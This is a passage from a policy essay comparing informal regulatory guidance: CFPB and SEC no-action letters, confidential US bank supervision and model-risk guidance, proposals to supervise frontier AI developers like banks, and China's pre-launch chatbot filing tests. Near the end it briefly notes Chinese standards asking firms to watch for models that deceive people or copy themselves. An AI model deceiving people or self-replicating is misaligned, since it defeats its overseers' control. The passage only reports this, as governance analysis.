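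This last condition led to the end of the arrangement. On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add a significant number of new variables. The CFPB said it needed time to evaluate them rigorously. Upstart asked to be released from the letter instead, and the bureau ended it on 8 June. Upstart said it needed to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change (Orrick, *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter*, 2022). It also cited changing priorities at the bureau (Manas, *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request*, 2022).

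The bureau's priorities seem to have changed. In 2017 it expected to learn from Upstart's data. In 2022, under a different director, it described the letter as "special regulatory treatment" that had immunised the company from charges under fair-lending law. By then the experiment had become a large business, with Upstart's partner banks making $11.8 billion of loans in 2021.

I think Upstart's stated reason would have been enough on its own.

 

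Its application reported nine major versions of the model since 2014, roughly one every eight months. A letter tied to a described model suits a product that stays the same. Reviewing every significant change would slow the company down, but without those reviews the agency would be protecting a model it had never examined. Any AI developer that sought a letter about a model would face this problem.

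Access was also narrow. Banking Dive reported in 2019 that Upstart was still the only company with a no-action letter from the bureau. Competitors could read the letter but could not rely on it. Payactiv, whose product gives workers access to their wages before payday, had an individual approval that ended in the same summer as Upstart's. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) reports that in October 2021, 96 organisations and individuals had criticised Payactiv's approval and urged the bureau to regulate such products as credit.

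### When the SEC stopped answering

SEC staff recently stopped giving their views on whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals from a vote, a question companies had asked for decades. Rule 14a-8 requires companies to put certain shareholder proposals to a vote but lists grounds for excluding them. A company that wanted to exclude a proposal used to send staff its reasons. Staff considered these along with anything the shareholder sent, as the SEC's *Informal Procedures Regarding Shareholder Proposals* (2019) describes, and gave an informal view. Courts rarely had to interpret the rule because both sides generally deferred to the staff, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026).

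On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop giving these views for the coming season, with one narrow exception that no company used. They cited the backlog after a long government shutdown and the extensive guidance already available, according to Goodwin's *SEC Announces Significant Change in Approach to Shareholder Proposals* (2025). A company could still get a letter by stating, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a shareholder proposal. Staff would then reply that they did not object, without considering whether the company was right.

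Companies became more cautious about excluding shareholder proposals, although some investors had expected them to throw out most. Morrison's *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review* (2026) reported that companies sent 227 letters seeking to exclude proposals, down from 355 the year before, and excluded 174 proposals, down from 192. Shareholders had also submitted fewer proposals, so the percentage excluded rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026), which covered a different period and left out withdrawn notices, found a steeper fall of 48.5% in exclusion notices.

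Morrison's figures suggest that companies asked less often in 2026 than in 2025 but succeeded more often, with exclusions rising from about 54 to 77 for every 100 letters. Companies may have dropped their weaker cases, or they may have won some that staff would once have refused. The totals don't show which, but both probably happened.

Companies had reasons not to exclude shareholder proposals. Gerber and Gim (2026) explain in *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* that a staff letter used to shield companies from investor criticism as well as from enforcement. Without a staff view on the merits, a company had to consider the risk of a lawsuit or a campaign against its directors. Many proposals were likely to get few votes anyway, so it was often easier to include them.

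That caution depended on who had made the proposal. Glass Lewis found that the proportion of exclusion notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half. One individual, John Chevedden, had submitted about 45% of the proposals that companies excluded. Unlike most individuals, institutions can afford to sue. Six shareholders sued. Three settled quickly, two failed to get an injunction, and New York State's pension fund won one that forced the retailer BJ's to include the fund's proposal on deforestation. The loss of the old procedure hurt small shareholders most, because it had given them a free opinion from someone neutral.

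A report by the Shareholder Rights Group, summarised in Mondaq's *Shareholder Rights Group Report Recaps 2026 Shareholder Proposal Season*, identified the exclusion of proposals on novel issues, such as immigration policy, as one of the biggest hurdles of the season. The group represents shareholders who make proposals, so it has an interest in the issue, but the finding is plausible. Companies can apply old letters to familiar questions for years after staff stop writing new ones, but they have no such letters for new questions.

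Two investor groups sued the SEC in March 2026, arguing that the new policy was really a rule and needed notice and comment. The case was still under way in June (Pollard, *Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2026). SEC staff went further on 14 August, announcing in the *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) that they would immediately stop responding to companies about shareholder proposals altogether.

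A month later the commission proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, saying that it exceeds the SEC's legal authority. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC also objects that the rule makes it judge questions of state law that others should decide. Because this would change a codified rule, the public had 60 days to comment. McRitchie (2026), who opposes the change, writes in *Lobby Day* that the comment period closed on 20 November and that a final vote could come before the 2027 season. Staff had not needed a comment period to end the informal answers, although companies and shareholders had relied on them just as heavily.

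### Requests that leave no trace

Published letters probably make staff look more accommodating than they are. Suppose 100 companies approach an agency, and staff are willing to grant 60 of the requests. Of the other 40 companies, 30 learn in conversation that staff will refuse, so they withdraw or never file. The public record then contains 60 approvals and 10 refusals, a success rate of 86% when the true rate is 60%. The 30 missing cases would also have been among the most useful to other companies, since they show the limits of what staff will allow.

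Experienced lawyers can partly make up for this. A firm that brings many requests to the same staff remembers the ones that failed, and its clients benefit. A company asking for the first time has only the published letters. Medical device makers can similarly learn a lot by meeting officials before they apply for approval, and banks hear from their examiners continuously, but outsiders see little of these exchanges. An agency could reduce the advantage with little effort by publishing anonymous summaries of the requests it discouraged, with its reasons. Companies might be less frank if they expected this. The SEC had the same worry before 1970, but it has published letters under companies' own names ever since, and companies have kept asking.

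## Confidential supervision in banking

A bank hears its regulator's views without asking, whereas a company has to request a no-action letter. Supervision is ongoing, mostly confidential oversight of a company by examiners, and is separate from writing rules or prosecuting breaches. Three federal agencies do most of it for US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the state-chartered banks that are its members, along with companies that own banks. State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

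### The examination cycle

Most banks go through a full examination every 12 to 18 months, while examiners review the largest all year. A full examination starts with a request for documents, such as loan files, board minutes, internal audits and written policies. Examiners read these, check a sample of loans and question the managers responsible. Towards the end, they discuss their provisional findings with the bank, so managers can correct a misunderstanding or start fixing a problem before the examiners write up their findings for the board of directors.

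The most important findings are called matters requiring attention, or MRAs. In a final rule published in the Federal Register (2026), the OCC and the FDIC describe MRAs as concerns that are serious enough to go to the board and that require the bank to take corrective action. The practice is older than most of the agencies' powers to punish banks. Instructions to national bank examiners from 1951 described the comments on matters requiring attention as one of the most important sections of the report.

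Examiners also give the bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5, known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

If a bank doesn't fix a serious problem, the agency can ask its board to sign an informal agreement, which usually stays private. The next step is a formal order, which the agency generally has to publish. An agency can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", and can fine it for each day it knowingly or recklessly continues one. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance, which would put most ordinary banks out of business.

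### Why banks act before an order

Very few findings lead to an order, because banks have good reasons to respond when examiners first raise a problem. A worse rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and delay approval of a merger. A public order may frighten depositors and investors. The bank also has to deal with the same examiners again the following year.

Complying can be expensive too. The OCC's analysis of the 2026 rule lists the costs as staff time, training, new technology, internal audits and consultants, with top-tier consulting firms charging $300 to $1,200 an hour. Suppose a bank pays consultants $500 an hour for 2,000 hours of work on a documentation problem it considers trivial. The $1 million bill looks reasonable if the finding might otherwise delay a merger worth $50 million by a year.

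One commenter asked the agencies to state that MRAs are warnings and not binding orders. The agencies replied that a bank must act on an MRA, but that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that ignored one would therefore be defying a requirement without automatically giving the agency grounds for an order. Most banks would rather comply than risk further action by the agency.

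### What other banks cannot see

Banks generally can't disclose their ratings or findings without the agency's permission. A bank that buys an AI model may therefore struggle to tell the supplier exactly what the examiner objected to, which makes the problem harder to fix. In a comment to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the government to let banks share supervisory information with their outside service providers when this is needed to answer examiners' questions.

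Some of this secrecy is justified. News of a poor rating could start a run on a bank that otherwise had time to recover, and bankers may be franker with examiners if their admissions stay private. But secrecy also prevents banks from learning from each other's examinations. When SEC staff answered the investment firm TCW, other firms could read the letter and copy the format. If an examiner accepts one bank's way of testing a credit model, another bank still has to find an acceptable way by itself, and can't check whether its own examiner is stricter.

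As with no-action letters, advisers who work for several banks learn some of the standard, but the public learns even less. One supporter of the 2026 rule complained that the wide use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision of individual banks. Outsiders also have trouble judging whether examiners are too strict or too lenient, because the evidence is in documents they can't read.

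### The leveraged lending guidance

Secrecy also makes it hard for researchers to measure how much examiners change what banks do. Leveraged lending, meaning loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt, was easier to study because the agencies published their expectations and there are good records of large corporate loans. In March 2013 the three federal agencies issued joint guidance that warned, among other things, that debt of more than six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would raise concerns in most industries. For a company with earnings of $50 million, that meant debt of more than $300 million. A bank could lawfully make such a loan, but it had to expect questions from examiners.

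Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, used data on syndicated loans, which several lenders share, to compare lending after the guidance by the most closely supervised banks with lending by other banks and by nonbanks, such as investment firms that don't take deposits. The guidance had little effect at first. Leveraged lending fell only after the agencies issued important clarifications in November 2014, in a set of answers to common questions, and it fell mainly at large, closely supervised banks.

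Banks may have delayed because they didn't understand what the guidance required until the agencies clarified it, or they may have understood it well enough and waited to see whether examiners would insist. The timing supports the first explanation, but the difference between banks supports the second, because smaller banks could read the same clarifications but had fewer examiners watching them. Both probably played a part, and the study can't fully separate them because examiners may also have taken the clarifications as a signal to be firmer.

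Much of the lending moved to nonbanks, which the guidance did not cover. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but they did find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending. If so, banks still carried some of the risk indirectly. The agencies changed what the supervised banks did, but it is unclear how much safer they made the financial system. The study is more convincing on the first point because the purpose of the nonbanks' borrowing is partly inferred.

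In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies have to send such rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them, and the banking agencies had not sent this one. The Act's definition of a rule includes general statements of policy, so the finding did not make the guidance binding on banks. Congress never overturned it, but officials soon stressed publicly that banks were free to depart from it. The OCC and the FDIC rescinded it in December 2025, partly on the grounds that it had pushed this kind of lending out of the banks they regulate.

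### The crypto pause letters

The leveraged lending guidance was public, but in 2022 and 2023 the FDIC used confidential letters to ask individual banks to pause, or not to expand, activities involving crypto-assets such as bitcoin. It had already asked all the banks it supervised to tell it about any plans for such activities. In the letters, it also asked for more information while it considered the risks. Its inspector general found in October 2023 that the FDIC had set no expected time for finishing its reviews and had not made clear what would end them.

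A pause with no end date works much like a ban, but the agency doesn't have to justify it as one, and a bank can't easily challenge it because the agency hasn't made a decision. Other banks couldn't tell whether the FDIC objected to particular products or to crypto in general, and the industry came to suspect that it objected to crypto in general. The letters became public only after Coinbase, a crypto exchange, backed a lawsuit under the freedom of information law. The FDIC released redacted copies starting in December 2024 and a much larger set of documents in February 2025, under new leadership that had criticised the earlier policy.

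An agency could reasonably want time to understand a business that was changing as quickly as crypto, and Wu's defence of informal pressure fits such cases. Crypto prices crashed in 2022, and in March 2023 Signature Bank failed, which the FDIC supervised and which had many crypto companies among its depositors. But the FDIC gave banks no date or test that would show the pause was temporary. In March 2025 the agency reversed its policy and told banks they could engage in permissible crypto activities without its prior approval.

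### Silicon Valley Bank

The opposite failure happened in California, where examiners had seen serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank but did not make it fix them in time. The bank had grown very quickly on deposits from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

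According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had identified weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in annual examinations from 2020 to 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on this until November 2022. They planned to lower the related rating, but the bank failed before they did. They had also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement that the bank never received.

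The bank's customers knew none of this. If they had seen the findings a year earlier, some might have moved their money gradually or demanded changes, but they might also have started the run sooner.

Officials still disagree about the lesson. The OCC and the FDIC argue in their 2026 rule that the failures of that spring show why examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. They add that their new standard for MRAs would have let examiners act, since anyone could reasonably have foreseen in 2022 that rates would rise considerably. They are probably right about the standard, but examiners already had the power to issue a finding and didn't use it in time. The rule also wouldn't have covered Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised.

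Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, commissioned another report on Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In September 2026 she said its early results supported her call for new reporting practices among the Fed's supervisors, according to *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell, 2026). Better reporting might have brought the bank's problems to senior officials sooner, but it would not have helped if those officials had been as reluctant to act as the examiners were.

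### SR 11-7 and banks' use of AI

Bank supervision already reaches AI through guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The best-known text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. Under this guidance, banks were supposed to test whether a model's design made sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. They were also supposed to have it challenged by people who had not built it and knew enough to criticise it.

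These expectations suit a credit model with twenty known variables better than a large language model. A bank's validator can examine why income raises a credit score. Explaining why a general-purpose model gave a particular answer is much harder, and the bank often can't inspect a model it rents from a supplier. Validators can still test such a model's answers, but they can say less about whether its design is sound.

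SR 11-7 seems to have made banks more careful about AI, although the evidence comes mostly from the industry and its advisers. The Consumer Bankers Association wanted the government to clarify how the guidance applied to AI and to close gaps in agency staff's knowledge, because it thought those gaps led to "ungrounded concerns". A trade group can be expected to blame regulators, but the OCC also had to explain in 2025 that its guidance should not be read as requiring community banks to validate their models every year. An agency has little reason to publish such a clarification unless banks or examiners have been treating a suggestion as a requirement.

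The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, and the OCC published the same text in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are new and changing fast. The agencies promised to ask the public for information about how banks use them.

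Banks therefore lost the old guidance without getting any for the systems they were most unsure about. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concluded that bankers would have to sort out the AI questions themselves. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that existing risk-management expectations still applied to these systems. Despite the promise not to criticise, examiners can still criticise weak model-risk management when they link it to an unsafe practice or a violation of law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains.

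By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter in reporting that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. A bank that gets the same question about its AI agents at two examinations in a row will reasonably conclude that the agency expects an answer, whether or not the guidance covers such agents.

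Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even without new rules. Some state attorneys general want more. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that they were urging Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

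### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The change to model-risk guidance was part of a wider effort to limit what examiners can demand. The OCC and the FDIC proposed their rule on unsafe practices and MRAs in October 2025, received 36 comments and adopted it on 27 August 2026. It took effect on 2 November. For the first time, a regulation defines the "unsafe or unsound practice" for which the agencies can punish a bank, and it separates three kinds of criticism:

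| Kind of criticism | What the agency must find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to harm them or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | The agency may issue an order or a fine |
| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent conduct that has caused such harm or could reasonably be expected to create either danger, or an actual violation of banking law | The bank must correct the problem |
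| Supervisory observation | A weakness that falls short of an MRA | The bank may decide to do nothing |

Supervisory observations are meant to let examiners keep giving advice without turning it into an order. Examiners can't require a plan in response, track whether the bank follows the advice, or turn an observation into an MRA just because the bank ignored it twice. But they can use the underlying facts to support a rating, so a bank worried about its rating may treat an observation as less optional than the rule makes it.

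The new definitions are also less precise than they look. The agencies refused to set a figure for "material" harm or a probability for "likely" because they thought numbers would give a false sense of precision. The threshold varies with a bank's size and complexity, but the agencies declined to publish tiers or a chart of how it varies. In Kaplow's terms, they have adopted a standard, and examiners will supply much of its content in confidential reports. The OCC did publish its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes. That should help a bank judge whether its examiner is following the agency's instructions.

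The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and to save banks more than $100 million. It concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks, but considers this unlikely. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes the change as leaving banks more of the responsibility for managing risk. Critics of the proposal argued that weak policies and procedures are often early signs of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this did not match their experience, but they gave little evidence. Much of the evidence is confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the agencies' claim.

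The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Because the Fed set its limits on informal supervision through guidance, a future vice chair could drop them more easily than a rule. In June, Bowman (2026) told a House committee about the Fed's reforms. The Fed's review of outstanding MRAs had found that many concerned procedures or documentation, according to Starling Insights' *US Fed’s Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities* (2026). In October the Fed announced that it would reorganise its supervision into five regions, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

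The agencies are also revising the CAMELS rating. FindKnowDo's *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight* describes the system as largely unchanged since 1979. In May 2026 the council through which the banking agencies coordinate proposed to base ratings more on factors that materially affect a bank's finances. The change could matter more than the new rule on MRAs, because the rating gives examiners' optional advice much of its force. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision*, which is broadly sympathetic to the rule, says the rule's success will depend on how the agencies carry it out.

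Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap their new limits on examiners, warning that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. The OCC and FDIC rule allows findings about cybersecurity, and it lists unsupported operating systems and slow software updates as examples of weaknesses that other controls may not make up for. But the examiner has to connect the weakness to material financial harm. That may be difficult before an attack has happened, particularly if attackers' abilities are improving faster than the agencies' records of past losses can show.

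### What would transfer to AI developers

Some proposals for AI would copy the structure of bank regulation, in which the law covers a company and everything risky it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that regulation apply to large AI developers as organisations, instead of being triggered by a particular model's features or uses. For example, the law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

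Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the difference between banks and drug companies. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions rarely make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve it once. A failure inside a bank, however, can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI developers are more like banks. A thief could steal a developer's secret methods, an employee could sabotage its safety systems, or the company could quietly abolish an internal check. A review of one model before its release might catch none of these.

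Regulating the company also avoids arguments about definitions. California's bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from thinking for longer when answering a question. OpenAI also released a smaller version that the bill would almost certainly not have covered. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could instead report regularly on any dangerous new abilities it had found, and nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model.

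Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with such tricks, and with so few developers the attempt would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. They admit that they have no very good answer to this. The leveraged lending study found that lending moved to nonbanks when examiners pressed the banks, which is some reason to worry, although a company can't start training frontier models as easily as an investment fund can make a loan.

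The proposal leaves open how strict the oversight should be, with options ranging from disclosure requirements to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants. Bank-style examiners would fall between these. They could watch how a developer works between releases, raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, and check later whether the company had fixed it.

Bank examiners can issue matters requiring attention (MRAs) because Congress gave them the power to inspect banks. No US federal agency has a comparable general right to inspect AI developers, so a developer can refuse to show officials its records. Officials also have nothing like the FDIC's power to take away deposit insurance, which banks need. Informal findings about an AI developer would therefore depend on its goodwill or on threats from another part of the government, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

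Placing resident examiners at frontier AI developers would require few people by the standards of bank supervision. The OCC alone supervises 986 institutions, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Ten examiners at each would make 50 to 100 people, more than the 36 who evaluate models at the EU's AI Office. The harder problem would be hiring people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the developers' own researchers, who are usually paid much more than officials.

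The lack of anything like accounting data is harder to solve. Banks report their capital, losses and liquidity every quarter in a standard form, and examiners can compare a bank with hundreds of others, including ones that later failed. AI developers have no agreed measure of how close a model is to causing a disaster, and they design many of the tests themselves. Examiners of AI developers would have to rely more on judgement than bank examiners do, even as bank regulators are trying to reduce that reliance.

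The new banking standard would also be a poor one to copy. Its test is whether a practice could materially harm the bank's own finances, but the main reason to have examiners for frontier AI would be harm to outsiders. An AI developer could release a model that helps criminals attack hospitals and still have a very profitable year. One commenter on the banking rule similarly pointed out that a large bank might cause or spread trouble without suffering much from it. The agencies replied that risk to the wider financial system was outside the rule's scope.

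Confidential examinations might still make developers more candid, which matters while they know far more about their models than officials do. But developers, like banks, couldn't learn from each other's findings. Anonymous summaries would help less than they do in banking, because competitors could often guess which of five to ten companies a summary described. Officials could instead publish what examiners ask. Pape reported that the association of state bank regulators did this for AI at banks in September 2026, releasing the questions, documents and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use. Any bank can now prepare for those questions without seeing another bank's answers.

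## Learning by resubmission in China's AI registration

Chinese AI developers also face examiners, but before launch. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must first satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials question the model, and if they dislike the answers, the company changes the model and resubmits it. Since 2024 the state has published much of the exam's format, including how many questions a company should prepare for its own tests, but not the questions that officials ask.

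### Who has to file

The duty comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the government issued in July 2023. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. An older regulation defines the phrase mostly by example. Li and Xu's law firm note on using such models, *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, lists forums, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could move people to a particular action. Almost any public chatbot fits that description.

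Read literally, Article 17 requires little. It borrows the filing procedure from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to submit their details. In practice, the CAC added a second, much tougher procedure for generative AI, which companies must complete before launch. Bit Wise reconstructed this procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and from interviews in spring 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The lawyers said the older filing was largely a formality, while in the newer one the authorities repeatedly tested the model. One of them said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

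Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) cites the same shift as a warning to the United States but offers no new evidence of how it came about.

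Zhang's description more closely matches a lighter route for companies that build on somebody else's model. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, distinguishes full filing from "registration", which is for services that directly call an already filed model. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, from a firm that sells help with the process, bases the distinction on control of the model. A company needs full filing if it trained the model, runs an open-source model itself or fine-tunes a model's weights. If it only adds prompt templates to a filed model, registration may be enough.

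It is less clear whether the requirement covers products sold only to businesses. Another AppInChina guide, *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, advises judging these case by case, because local regulators may interpret "provided to the public" differently. Bit Wise also heard of officials applying the requirement to some business-only products.

### From the local office to the national one

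A developer usually completes the ordinary algorithm filing first. For the full filing, it tests its own model and sends the provincial office of the CAC a report on the results. According to Bit Wise, the other attachments are the user agreement, the developer's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The developer also creates accounts that officials can use to question the model. According to the Guangzhou guide, the provincial office then sends the application to the national CAC, which publishes the names and numbers of the services that pass.

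It is less clear who tests the models. Some of the lawyers said provincial offices did it themselves, others said those offices only forwarded the documents, and some had heard that the CAC used outside agencies. The practice may differ between provinces. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, a Financial Times report (McMorrow and Hu, 2024), described officials from the CAC's local arms putting batches of questions to models, many about President Xi Jinping and other politically sensitive subjects, and reviewing the training data. At one company in Hangzhou, a special team carried out the audit in the company's conference room.

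### What a refusal tells the company

The Hangzhou company failed its first review, and an employee told McMorrow and Hu that the reason wasn't very clear. Staff asked people at other companies what had worked for them. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The process took months, and the company passed on its second attempt.

This is one unnamed person's account, but Bit Wise's lawyers described the same cycle of fine-tuning and testing until the CAC was satisfied. One said that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, although some may be stuck in the cycle for a long time. Without a formal refusal, a company has little to appeal, much like the banks that received the FDIC's open-ended pause letters on crypto. The CAC also appears to keep talking to companies after approval and launch, as it does with social media platforms.

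A developer can also learn from approved rivals by asking their public chatbots sensitive questions and copying their refusals. Other companies hire firms to guide them through the process. In 2024, staff at such firms told McMorrow and Hu that the CAC limited how many questions a model could decline during the tests. Woo (2025) reported in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that Beijing had formalised its rules that November after working on them with AI companies, and that the requirements had by then led to specialised agencies that help companies pass.

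These agencies have much the same advantage as American securities lawyers who remember which no-action requests failed. The agencies' knowledge of past failures is probably more useful, because the SEC publishes its staff's letters, while the CAC publishes only a list of successful registrations.

Some officials now offer similar help. Beijing's city government introduced "one-on-one" guidance for companies and said this had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city was assessing its own programme, and companies' greater experience and clearer written standards may also have shortened filing times. Still, talking to the reviewer plausibly saves companies a round or two of guessing.

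Filings have grown quickly. The figures for 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), an announcement of 20 November:

| Cumulative total | Services with full filing | Applications with local registration |
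|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 37 full filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the volume and might reserve thorough reviews for riskier models. Some of the volume now goes through the lighter route, which had 520 new registrations in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 497 full filings.

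None of these figures is a failure rate. The news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed their filing, but the rest did not necessarily fail. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

### What the state has written down

The practice began to reach paper in February 2024. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually known by its number, TC260-003, told companies how to assess themselves before filing. TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and several AI start-ups helped draft the document, so some of the companies under review had a hand in the format of the exam. It names 31 risks, ranging from incitement to subvert state power to the disclosure of trade secrets, and sets these minimums:

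| Test | Question bank | Random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Companies also have to check their training data. If reviewers read a random sample of 4,000 items, at least 96% must be acceptable. The list of sensitive keywords should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

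A national standard followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. This made the text more official, but only the 90% pass rate is in the main body, while the question banks, sample sizes and refusal rates are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, indicates. However, it states that it supports the work of filing and registration, so a developer that ignored the appendix would be taking a considerable risk.

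TC260-003 required companies to take measures, such as suspending service, against users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard drops these thresholds and leaves each company to set and announce its own.

Officials may have expected more than the written minimums. Five months after TC260-003 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes the passage. These figures are at least ten times the published minimums, so a company that prepared only what the document required would have fallen far short. In December 2025, Woo reported a 2,000-question test, which matches the written figure. The gap may have closed, or the two reports may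 describe different parts of the process.

Officials keep plenty of discretion. The published percentages apply to questions the company writes and tests itself, and a model that does well on those can still do badly on the officials' questions. Many of the 31 risks are open-ended, such as harming "the national image", and several of the lists end with a catch-all category for other violations. In Kaplow's terms, the 90% threshold is a rule, but a standard determines whether a given answer counts towards it. The CAC also decides when a model has improved enough to stop testing it.

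The system is far more developed for speech than for dangerous abilities. Under TC260-003, companies were asked to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but the document included no test for these abilities. The national standard leaves the passage out.

### How fast a developer can learn

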